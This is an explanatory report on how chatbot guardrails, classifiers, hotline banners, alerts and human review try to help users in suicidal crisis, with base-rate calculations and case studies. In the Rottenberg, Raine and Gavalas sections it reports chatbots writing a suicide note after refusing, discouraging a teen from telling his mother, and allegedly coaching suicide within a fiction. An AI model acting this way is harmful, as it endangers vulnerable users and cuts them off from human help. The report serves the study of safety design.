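# Chatbot Restrictions and Human Intervention as Safeguards for People in Mental-Health Crisis

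## Mental-health crises, chatbot safeguards and human help

A mental-health crisis is a period of acute distress that overwhelms a person's ability to cope, often with suicidal thoughts. People in crisis have long turned to relatives, doctors and telephone lines. Many now also confide in AI chatbots, programs that answer in conversational text. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is roughly 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users cited in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

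Chatbot companies have responded mainly with guardrails, technical measures that limit or steer what a chatbot does. Critics reply that safety depends on another person noticing the danger and acting on it. These are different kinds of help, and each has several parts.

A reader in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada. If life is in immediate danger, the number to call is 911 in those countries and 112 in much of Europe. The Find a Helpline directory lists local services.

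### Crisis and suicidal ideation

Definitions of a crisis vary with the setting. Clinicians often start from a diagnosis or a set of symptoms. Ajmani and colleagues, who surveyed people about using chatbots in a crisis, preferred everyday language and told recruits that a crisis is an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning. It may involve suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe hopelessness. Some people injure themselves without wanting to die, often to relieve emotional pain. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, treat such self-injury as a separate behavior, though it often occurs in the same people and is associated with a higher risk of later suicide.

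Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, and clinicians commonly grade it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview. *Love and Suicide*, a study that used the scale, lists its five levels. The mildest is passive ideation, a wish to be dead or to go to sleep and not wake up. The other four are active ideation, in which the person thinks of killing themself. They progress from the thought alone to thinking about a method, intending to act, and then having a plan. The interviewer asks about method, intent and plan only if the person has reported active thoughts.

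Suicidal ideation can change quickly. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2024) had 82 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt rate their ideation from 0 to 10 four times a day for three weeks. Active ideation averaged 1.2, but participants' highest ratings averaged 4.5. About a third of the variation was within individuals over time, and the rest was between individuals. They also cite an earlier study of 54 people who had recently attempted suicide, in which about one rating in three differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation. They conclude from such findings that ideation can go from low to high intensity within a few hours. The participants were few, mostly young women, and already known to be at risk, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone who mentions suicide to a chatbot.

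A person's reassuring answer in the morning is therefore weak evidence that they will be safe that evening. Forecasts over longer periods are poor too. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *FAQ*, from the group behind the Columbia scale, is more hopeful, saying that most people are suicidal for only a short time, so getting someone through a crisis can save their life.

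### Three kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions on almost any subject. Their makers did not build them as mental-health services, but they are the most widely used chatbots, and many people in crisis use them because nothing else is available.

Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, play a friend, partner or fictional character over weeks or months. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, write that companies design these products for engagement and emotional connection, which may conflict with the limits a helper has to set in a crisis. The researchers work at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message crisis service. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025.

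Zuromski and colleagues exclude purpose-built therapy apps, such as Wysa, from their review because these apps have an explicit clinical aim and raise separate regulatory questions. It is therefore hard to judge ChatGPT by a therapy app's good trial result, or a therapy app by a companion chatbot's failure.

The same model can power products of all three kinds, but guardrails do not automatically come with it. Meta, for example, offers a safety filter for its Llama models but lets developers decide whether to use it.

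### What happens to a message

When a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that they want to die, the first safeguard is how the model has been trained to respond. In December 2025, Anthropic described two ways it shapes Claude's responses. During training, it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit human raters' preferences and the company's own idea of how Claude should behave. It also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the user toward help.

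The chatbot usually refuses any dangerous request and urges the user to contact a person or service outside the chat. Companies differ on what else the reply should contain. Saltz and Leibowicz found that in early 2026, Google's policy was to redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI had ChatGPT keep talking, expressing empathy and offering "grounding" exercises that draw attention back to the senses.

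Detection software works alongside the model, relying mainly on classifiers, small AI models that sort text into categories. Anthropic runs one on Claude conversations to find possible suicidal thoughts, and it also detects fiction about suicide and requests for advice on helping somebody else. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training. Some danger is apparent only when several messages are considered together, perhaps from different days. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for such cases. These short notes carry relevant facts from one chat into a later one and expire after a limited time.

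Users at risk are hard to detect accurately because they are rare. At the 0.15% rate, 150 of every 100,000 users are at risk. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other users would flag about 149 people who are at risk and about 1,000 who are not. Only about 13% of the flagged users would be at risk, a share called the positive predictive value. The company can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs before the software reacts, but then it misses more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false alarms.

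A chatbot service can also switch models when it detects signs of distress. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which spend longer working through the context before they reply. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that in December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, but kept it for those who paid more. OpenAI's stated reason was that its new default model scored better on safety tests.

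A hotline banner is an on-screen notice with contact details for crisis services. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Claude's detection system triggers the banner independently of the model's reply. The banner shows services near the user, drawn from a directory that the organization ThroughLine maintains, and may link to a tool for writing a safety plan. If the user dismisses it, it stays hidden for about two hours. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helpline, which protects privacy but means that a user who calls has to explain their situation again.

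Age limits apply more to accounts than to individual messages. Anthropic requires Claude users to state that they are 18 or over, looks for signs in conversations that they are younger, and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI lets parents link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over and applies stricter rules to the child's chats. Young people can give a false age, and Saltz and Leibowicz describe reliable age checks without identity documents as an unsolved technical problem.

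All these measures, from training to age limits, normally work automatically, though staff handle some disputed accounts. When a measure leads the chatbot to give a hotline number, no helper learns of the crisis unless the user gets in touch.

In human review, a person at the company reads conversations that software has flagged. In August 2025 OpenAI said it used such reviewers for threats against other people. They could ban accounts or refer imminent threats to the police, but the company did not refer self-harm cases, citing privacy. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with a human helper.

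An alert is a notice sent outside the company, to a parent, a chosen contact or an authority, that a user may be at risk. OpenAI sends alerts to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and in May 2026 it began to let adults name a friend or relative to receive them, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. Unlike human review alone, which involves only an employee the user has never met, an alert can bring in someone who may know the user well, provided that this person reads it in time and knows what to do.

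### Who the human helpers are

Friends and family are often the first to notice signs of a crisis. The Columbia Lighthouse Project notes that many people who would not tell a clinician about suicidal thoughts drop hints to those around them. It attributes this to ambivalence, because almost everyone who considers suicide is also partly unwilling to die.

Trained laypeople are the next source of help. Gatekeeper training teaches laypeople, such as schoolteachers, to notice warning signs, ask about suicide and connect anyone at risk to help. A well-known version is QPR, which stands for "question, persuade, refer". Asking the Columbia questions doesn't require a clinical background either, and online training in their use can take as little as 20 minutes.

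A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service that connects people in crisis with trained responders, who may be counselors, volunteers or people who have been through a crisis themselves. Crisis lines are free and most are open day and night, though callers sometimes wait. They give immediate support and can point callers to longer-term care, but do not provide it.

Clinicians can assess a patient over time and offer treatment such as dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches people to bear painful emotions and manage them without self-harm. Zuromski and colleagues report that this therapy reduces suicidal thoughts among young people, while the evidence for most other psychosocial treatments in that age group is weak or insufficient. Clinicians also have duties that chatbots lack. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician quoted in Coast Reporter, said clinicians have a responsibility to intervene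 when a patient is at high risk, if necessary by holding the person against their will. Mehrotra said chatbots mostly leave the user to deal with the problem.

Emergency services deal with immediate danger to life. A crisis line may call them when a responder judges the risk to be imminent, a step known as active rescue. Active rescue can lead to an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital, and people with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that some people avoid helplines for this reason. Minorities who face a higher risk of police violence have another reason to be cautious.

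By some counts, more than half of people with mental-health conditions never seek treatment. The Goldberg-Huxley model, a standard account of how people reach psychiatric care, describes a series of filters: recognition, disclosure, referral and access. Someone may get no further than telling a friend who doesn't realize they need help, or may accept a referral and then face a waiting list.

### What a crisis counselor does

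Ajmani and colleagues describe two aims of crisis intervention, which are to calm the acute distress and to keep the person safe afterwards. A counselor listens first and then asks directly whether the person is thinking about suicide. The Columbia Lighthouse Project cites a review of 13 papers published between 2001 and 2014, none of which showed a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation after people answered such questions. In a 2005 study of high school students, the questions lowered distress among depressed students. These findings do not support the fear, common among laypeople, that asking about suicide will plant the idea.

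If someone reports suicidal thoughts, the counselor tries to judge how close the danger is by asking whether the person intends to act, has a plan, has the means within reach, and has attempted suicide before. Past suicidal behavior and self-harm are the strongest predictors that clinicians have, and a chatbot usually has no record of them. Risk can change during a conversation, so the counselor may need to ask again before it ends.

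The counselor and caller can then make a safety plan together, writing down the caller's warning signs, things that help in a bad moment, people to contact, and ways to make the surroundings safer, such as putting dangerous things out of reach. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that advice to call 988 is not itself a safety plan. According to guidance Anthropic prepared with ThroughLine, if the danger still looks serious and immediate, the responder may have to involve others but will typically try to work with the caller first.

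The last part of the work is follow-up. Some services contact the caller again in the following days to ask how they are and whether the plan is working. A counselor may also arrange a warm handoff, connecting the person directly to the next helper instead of giving them a number. Zuromski and colleagues report that some chatbots now let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat, but the user still has to start that contact.

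## Why technical restrictions are called incremental

In early September 2025, OpenAI and Meta announced new protections for teenagers who talk to chatbots about suicide. OpenAI was preparing alerts for parents. Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide and self-harm with teenagers and would direct them to expert resources instead. Ryan McBain, a senior policy researcher at RAND who had just led a study of how three chatbots answer questions about suicide, called the companies' changes encouraging but said "these are incremental steps" (AP, 2025).

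McBain said that without independent benchmarks, clinical testing and enforceable standards, the public was still relying on companies to regulate themselves. None of these measures requires another person to step in during a crisis, so a guardrail could pass an independent test and meet a legal standard while giving the user only a phone number.

Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, commended OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction but called such measures "not nearly enough" in an interview for Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). She wants chatbots to connect users with other people, and to push harder for human contact as a user's distress rises. She also wants AI companies to help pay for crisis services, so that counselors are ready to take over directly from a chatbot.

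Many studies count a chatbot's reply as safe if it includes a crisis resource, such as a phone number. Zuromski and colleagues consider that a bare minimum because it makes the user responsible for the next step, which can be hard in a crisis. Whiteside describes a kind of tunnel vision in which people struggle to solve problems or remember that they have coped before. Stigma holds some people back, and young people may also worry that a helper will tell their parents.

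### The chain from disclosure to help

For a conversation with a chatbot to lead to effective human help, the user has to disclose the risk, the software has to recognize it, and the chatbot has to answer well. Then the user and a helper have to make contact, and the help has to work. A failure at any step can break this chain from disclosure to help.

Guardrails mostly affect whether a chatbot recognizes a crisis and how it answers. They also somewhat affect what users disclose, since a user has little reason to go on when the chatbot refuses to discuss suicide. A hotline banner makes a helper easier to reach, but the user still has to call. The outcome of the call then depends on the counselor, the caller and the care available afterwards.

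An alert comes closer to getting someone help, but it adds steps that can fail. For OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature to work, an adult user must have named someone in the settings, and that person must have accepted the invitation within a week. The software must then detect a serious concern, and a reviewer must agree. Finally, the contact must read a short message and act on it. The message gives only the general reason for concern and a link to advice on difficult conversations. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that the alerts for parents have had problems too.

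An example with invented numbers shows why critics focus on the step between the chatbot's answer and the helper. Suppose the software recognizes 90% of disclosures, the chatbot answers 90% of those well, 10% of the users who get a good answer reach a helper, and the help works for half of them. Then about 4% of disclosures lead to help that works (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5). Raising recognition from 90% to 99% increases that figure only to about 4.5%, while doubling the share of users who reach a helper increases it to about 8%.

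In this example, better detection is literally incremental because even perfect recognition would raise the total by only a ninth. But this result assumes that few people follow up a referral, which outsiders cannot check. Zuromski and colleagues note that companies do not share their click data, and that no study has examined whether young people use the services chatbots recommend. If half of users called, the case for a more active handoff would be weaker. The researchers also treat the handoff's effect on engagement and outcomes as an open question.

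A guardrail can also protect someone without leading them to a helper. If a model refuses to give dangerous information, the user may get through the worst hour without anyone else knowing. Whiteside counts limiting access to a person's preferred means among the most effective forms of suicide prevention, and suicidal crises are usually brief. A refusal is a weaker barrier than physically removing a dangerous item, because the user may find the information elsewhere, but it may still delay them.

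### How many people a detector would flag

When OpenAI published its 0.15% estimate in October 2025, it warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. The figure counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out people who hint at suicide. It also includes people who may not act on the plans they write about.

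OpenAI gave no newer estimate in its main posts on the subject in February and May 2026, and in September NPR was still using the 2025 data. But the number of weekly ChatGPT users had grown to more than 900 million by February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate had stayed the same, about 1.35 million of them would have shown explicit signs.

In a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Zuromski and colleagues found almost no research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots, so nobody outside the companies knows the actual rates.

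This detector would find 1,350 people at risk and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Its positive predictive value is therefore 1,350 divided by 11,335, or about 12%. The earlier example, with 99% sensitivity, reached only 13% because it produced the same number of false alarms. Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts the false alarms to about 1,000 and raises the positive predictive value to about 57%.

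| Weekly users | Assumed specificity | People at risk found | People at risk missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 1,350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 1.35 million | 150,000 | 9.985 million | 12% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 1.35 million | 150,000 | 998,500 | 57% |

The positive predictive value also depends on the true share of users at risk. At 99% specificity, it would be about 21% if that share were 0.3%, and about 6% if it were 0.075%.

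With a billion users and 99% specificity, reviewers would face about 11.3 million flagged people a week, or 67,000 an hour. If each case took five minutes, the company would need about 23,600 reviewers working 40 hours a week, or about 4,900 at 99.9% specificity. These estimates assume one review per flagged user and leave out supervision, breaks and the strain of reading such material all day.

The review teams that journalists and OpenAI describe are much smaller. OpenAI says "a small team of specially trained people" checks every Trusted Contact alert before it goes out, and that it tries to finish each review in under an hour. That workload is limited because the feature covers only adults who have named a contact. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at OpenAI cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages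 it has to sift.

Human review can nevertheless make alerts much more accurate. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the flagged users who are at risk and clears 90% of those who are not. Of the 11,335 people flagged per million, 2,214 would remain flagged, and 55% of them would be at risk. But the number of people missed would rise from 150 to 285. These figures are also optimistic, because the reviewer reads the same text as the software and may well misjudge the same ambiguous messages.

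At a positive predictive value of 12%, someone flagged by this detector is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as the average user. Whether that justifies acting depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. An unnecessary banner irritates the user for a moment. An unnecessary alert can break a confidence, and Zuromski and colleagues warn that a parent's involvement may itself put some young people at risk. An unnecessary police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and if police visited everyone flagged, about seven visits in eight would be mistaken. A company can therefore show banners on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence before it involves other people without the user's agreement.

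One way to get that evidence is to ask the user. A counselor who takes over a flagged chat can find out whether the user is in danger or writing a novel. The chatbot could also ask, at lower cost, but the judgment would again depend on software. Either approach avoids calling the police on a user based on a classifier alone.

### What another person can add

A friend may know that someone has lost a job, stopped sleeping or attempted suicide before. The friend may also notice changes in the person's voice or habits that never appear in a chat. A chatbot has only what the user types and what the company lets it keep from earlier conversations.

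Yet some people tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. A 29-year-old woman who later died by suicide had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In such a case, the people who know the rest of the user's life lack the information disclosed in the chat. Trusted Contact provides only part of it. OpenAI leaves chat details out of the alert to protect the user's privacy, so the contact has to ask the user about them.

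Physical presence is harder to replace. Someone in the same room can stay until the danger eases, put dangerous things out of reach or drive the person to a hospital. A chatbot can do none of this, but neither can a phone counselor, who would have to send somebody. At three in the morning, the friend who would have come over may be asleep, while the chatbot answers in seconds. The wait matters because suicidal thoughts can intensify quickly. Whiteside imagines a chatbot helping someone through "the next 10 minutes" with calming steps while it connects them to 988.

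People can also persist. A worried friend can call again the next day, and a counselor can ask what is stopping someone from getting help. Zuromski and colleagues cite promising work, done without chatbots, in which the helper identifies a person's particular obstacle and offers information to address it. It is unknown whether a chatbot could do this well. A chatbot can ask repeatedly, but the user can close the app, and there may be nobody who wonders why they stopped responding.

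The last difference is that clinicians have a duty to intervene and chatbots do not. That duty gives clinicians a reason to act even when the case is awkward or the patient objects. In MedCity News' *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences*, Annika Marie Schoene, a researcher at Northeastern University, describes the difference as a double standard. How far chatbot companies are liable is still in dispute.

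The same duty can discourage people from disclosing a crisis. *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* (Omary and Huddleston, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, lists fear of involuntary intervention among the reasons many Americans with mental-health conditions never seek professional help. To someone with that fear, a chatbot may feel safe because it cannot send anyone to their home. If it could, some users might say less, and the safeguard would fail because it depends on disclosure. A contact the user chose in advance is less likely to deter disclosure than a report to the police, though the user may later want to keep even that contact from knowing.

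All these advantages depend on a suitable person being available, and many people have no such helper. MedCity News puts the average wait for a psychiatric appointment at 67 days in person and 43 days by video. More than 160 million Americans live in areas with too few mental-health workers. These figures are a strong objection to proposals that people simply see a clinician instead, but a weaker one to crisis lines, which often connect a caller to a trained person the same night.

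Critics also cannot assume that human help will work. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for a crisis text service, report that such services reduce distress in the short term and that young people find them helpful, but they consider the evidence insufficient to show that the services reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior. Critics can argue for physical presence by pointing to things that only someone nearby can do, but they need evidence about outcomes to argue that a stranger's text messages are preferable to a chatbot's.

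### Small gains across a billion users

Guardrails that do little for each person could still help many people, because ChatGPT has so many users. At the 0.15% rate, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a better reply led one in a hundred of them to contact a helper, 15,000 more people would do so in a week. If it kept one in 10,000 from attempting suicide, 150 fewer people would make an attempt. Nobody has measured either effect, but a company can update the software for all of these users at once without recruiting any counselors.

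Errors also reach more people at this scale. If the chatbot gave a harmful reply to one in a hundred of the same users, 15,000 people would receive one. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told MedCity News that no model can ever be completely safe, because people will keep finding new gaps. A large user base therefore produces a net benefit only if the better replies outweigh the worse ones.

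Omary and Huddleston believe that chatbots may do more good than harm. They cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika in which 30 said, without being asked, that it had saved them from suicide. This testimony deserves to be taken seriously, but it comes from people who were still using Replika, and it cannot show what would have happened without it. Omary and Huddleston also suggest that there may be dozens of unseen good outcomes for every tragedy, but that number is a guess.

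They also point out that the American suicide rate began rising around 2000, long before chatbots, and declined slightly after 2018. This is good evidence that chatbots didn't cause the long rise, but it doesn't rule out a smaller harm hidden in the national total. It also doesn't show that chatbots help, since the decline began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Their stronger argument is against badly designed restrictions. They oppose the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would require age checks for chatbots and bar minors from companion chatbots. They write that many companies would avoid the subject of suicide altogether and offer only a hotline if they faced fines of $100,000 per violation. An abrupt referral can deepen shame and stop people from saying more. Like Zuromski and colleagues, they consider a bare phone number a poor response and worry about chatbots that refuse to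 talk, although they want fewer restrictions than those researchers do.

Some critics go further than McBain. After the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told reporters that a safety system is "simply useless" if the tool can give a child suicide instructions. That is a defensible standard for releasing a product to children, but it does not follow that the safeguard has no effect. A system that fails in some conversations may prevent harm in others, just as a crisis line can help many callers even though some never get through.

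Calling a safeguard "incremental" is a weaker criticism than calling it useless. It means that the safeguard may help but still leaves the person dependent on steps it cannot take for them. A company can show that a safeguard is useful by showing that people fare better with it than without it. To answer McBain's criticism, the company would also have to let outsiders test that result and hold it to a standard. Better scores on the company's own tests would not answer either criticism. OpenAI, for instance, estimated in October 2025 that its latest update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in suicide and self-harm conversations by 65%. That is a large improvement in the chatbot's replies, but the estimate does not measure how many users reached a helper or were safer a week later.

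Better software and human help also depend on each other. A company cannot alert a friend or offer a counselor until something has flagged the conversation. In the calculation above, raising the detector's specificity from 99% to 99.9% would not help the 150,000 people it misses, but it would reduce the number of reviewers needed from about 23,600 to 4,900, making it more realistic for a company to have a person review every flagged case.

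## What case records and real chat logs show

For a few people who died by suicide, reporters and lawyers have published enough of the chats to trace the steps from the person's disclosure of suicidal thoughts to any help that followed. The records vary in quality. Sophie Rottenberg's mother gave NPR her daughter's chat log. In Adam Raine's case, the public has mainly excerpts chosen by the two sides in a lawsuit. In Jonathan Gavalas's case, the public has the family's allegations and a short statement from Google. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a chat log alone cannot explain any of these deaths.

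### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg was 29 and had left her job as a health policy analyst in Washington when her mental health worsened in the fall of 2024. She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a local therapist. By Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died in early February 2025. According to NPR, her parents, therapist and best friend had not known how serious her condition was.

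Months later, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Most of it was everyday help with recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also used a prompt from Reddit to set the chatbot up as a therapist called Harry. When she told it that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan. The steps included talking to a therapist, asking a doctor about medication, and writing down triggers, coping strategies and emergency contacts, including 988. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988.

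The reply was a poor fit for Rottenberg, who already had a therapist and was hiding her suicidal thoughts from them. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who wants chatbots to connect users with people, read the log for NPR and thought Rottenberg's reasons for not telling her therapist or anybody else needed exploring. Whiteside would also have asked when the thoughts first came that day and what had happened just before, to learn what triggered them. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, says the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide, and that its long bulleted lists were easy to ignore. ChatGPT's guardrails also failed when it wrote a suicide note for Rottenberg after first refusing to.

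Reiley believes that the people around her daughter, Sophie, would have learned more about her distress if she had not had the chatbot. But in an essay quoted in Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death*, Reiley also wrote that a human therapist might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had Sophie committed, and that Sophie may have held back for fear of this. If that fear was the main obstacle, Sophie might have told nobody at all without the chatbot. The log contains only what she was willing to type, so it cannot show whether she would have confided in someone else.

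### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, describes the pressures on him. A chronic illness had flared up, and he had switched to online schooling, which left him more isolated. He was also taking medication and spending hours discussing suicide with the chatbot. The article concludes that nobody can know for certain why he died or what might have prevented it.

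His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Much of the public detail comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, and the following claims are allegations from it. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The software never stopped a conversation, and it gave a risk score of 0% to an alarming photograph that Adam sent hours before he died.

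If these figures are right, detection worked many times before it failed at the end. A better image classifier might have caught the photograph, but the larger problem was that nobody stepped in after the earlier flags. Even a company that reviewed only messages scoring above 90% would have had 23 chances to look at this account. When the Times asked OpenAI when an employee might read a conversation, a spokesperson pointed to a help page that listed four reasons, none of which was protecting a user in crisis: investigating abuse or a security incident, a user's request, legal requirements, and improving the model.

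OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, the company said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It also cited messages in which Adam said he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The family's complaint also quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Evidence from both sides therefore suggests that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, but it does not show whether the chats made them worse.

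The referral and flag counts are compatible. If 100 referrals had each answered a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would still have gone without one, although many of those had low scores. The referral count also leaves out the chatbot's other replies, some of which could have undone the effect of many referrals. Matthew Raine repeatedly saw helpline messages in his son Adam's chats, and the Times found that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended telling someone, but at other times it discouraged him from doing so. According to Edelson PC, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, the chatbot told him it was wise not to open up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that somebody would find it and stop him, it asked him not to.

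The two sides also differ on what other people knew. The complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that it was the only one that knew of his suicide attempts, and that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury without mentioning it, but she had said nothing. OpenAI's filing cites messages saying he had repeatedly reached out to people and they had ignored his cries for help. Both accounts rely on what Adam told the chatbot, and neither shows what those people saw or understood. His parents told the Times that he had seemed withdrawn and more serious than usual, but that they had not realized how much he was suffering until they read the chats.

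Maria Raine is a social worker and therapist, and Rottenberg's father is an expert on depression. Both were close by but lacked the crucial information, which was in the chats. These cases suggest that even relatives with relevant training may not notice a crisis unaided. They also support the use of alerts, which might have told the parents what they did not know. OpenAI had no alerts for relatives or friends at the time.

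The complaint also alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusals with an instruction to let suicidal users feel heard and never to quit the conversation, and that it did so to increase engagement. Before the lawsuit, a member of OpenAI's safety team had given the Times a different reason, saying that experts had advised that continued dialogue might offer better support and that users had found it jarring to be cut off. The complaint shows that OpenAI changed its instructions, but the motive is harder to infer.

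OpenAI told the Times that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. According to the complaint, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote to employees that some responses in the days before his death showed where "our safeguards did not work as intended".

The public has seen only part of the record. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) called the excerpts in the original complaint selective and said the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed. The Washington Post reported that month, in an article excerpted by Currier (2025), that none of the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI had reached trial. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that a court had combined a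 number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. On December 1, 2026, families were still fighting the company in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated lawsuits at 33.

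### The lawsuit over Gemini

In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Florida man who had been using its chatbot, Gemini. The suit alleges that two months of conversations ended in a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who also represents the Raines, says Gemini drew Jonathan into a fictional world.

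Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Jonathan it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times", but acknowledges that AI models are not perfect. However, Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports the family's allegation that Gemini did not refer him to a hotline or activate any safety tools.

It is also unclear what Google's software detected. The lawsuit alleges that "no self-harm detection was triggered" (Fortune, 2026). But according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026*, it also alleges that the account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags for self-harm and violence and that Google never intervened. Both allegations could be true if one system flagged messages and a second system, which was supposed to respond, did not.

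The complete chat log should show whether Gemini gave the referrals, and when. The timing matters because "many times" could describe hotline numbers given in the first week of a two-month spiral or in the last hour. The replies around each referral matter too. If the chatbot gave a number and then returned to the story, Jonathan may have taken the referral as part of the fiction. Someone who is delusional may also see no reason to call a hotline, however often the number appears.

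What people around him knew is less clear than in the other two cases. According to the suit, his parents found him a few days after he died. The suit also alleges that Gemini kept him from seeking treatment, CBS News reported. Neither allegation shows whether a relative or friend had noticed a change in him, or whether an alert would have reached someone who could help.

As of April 2026, Google had not yet answered the complaint, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026). Google updated Gemini's self-harm safeguards that month.

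### Chat logs from 19 users

A lawsuit usually presents the messages that support one side. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies whole conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people who report emotional harm from AI. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

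There were too many messages to read and label by hand, so the researchers had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, label each one using 28 categories. It marked 81 user messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Two researchers read all 81 and confirmed 69. The true number may well be higher, because the team set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms and did not search all the unmarked messages for missed cases. They also warn that users may refer to suicide through euphemisms.

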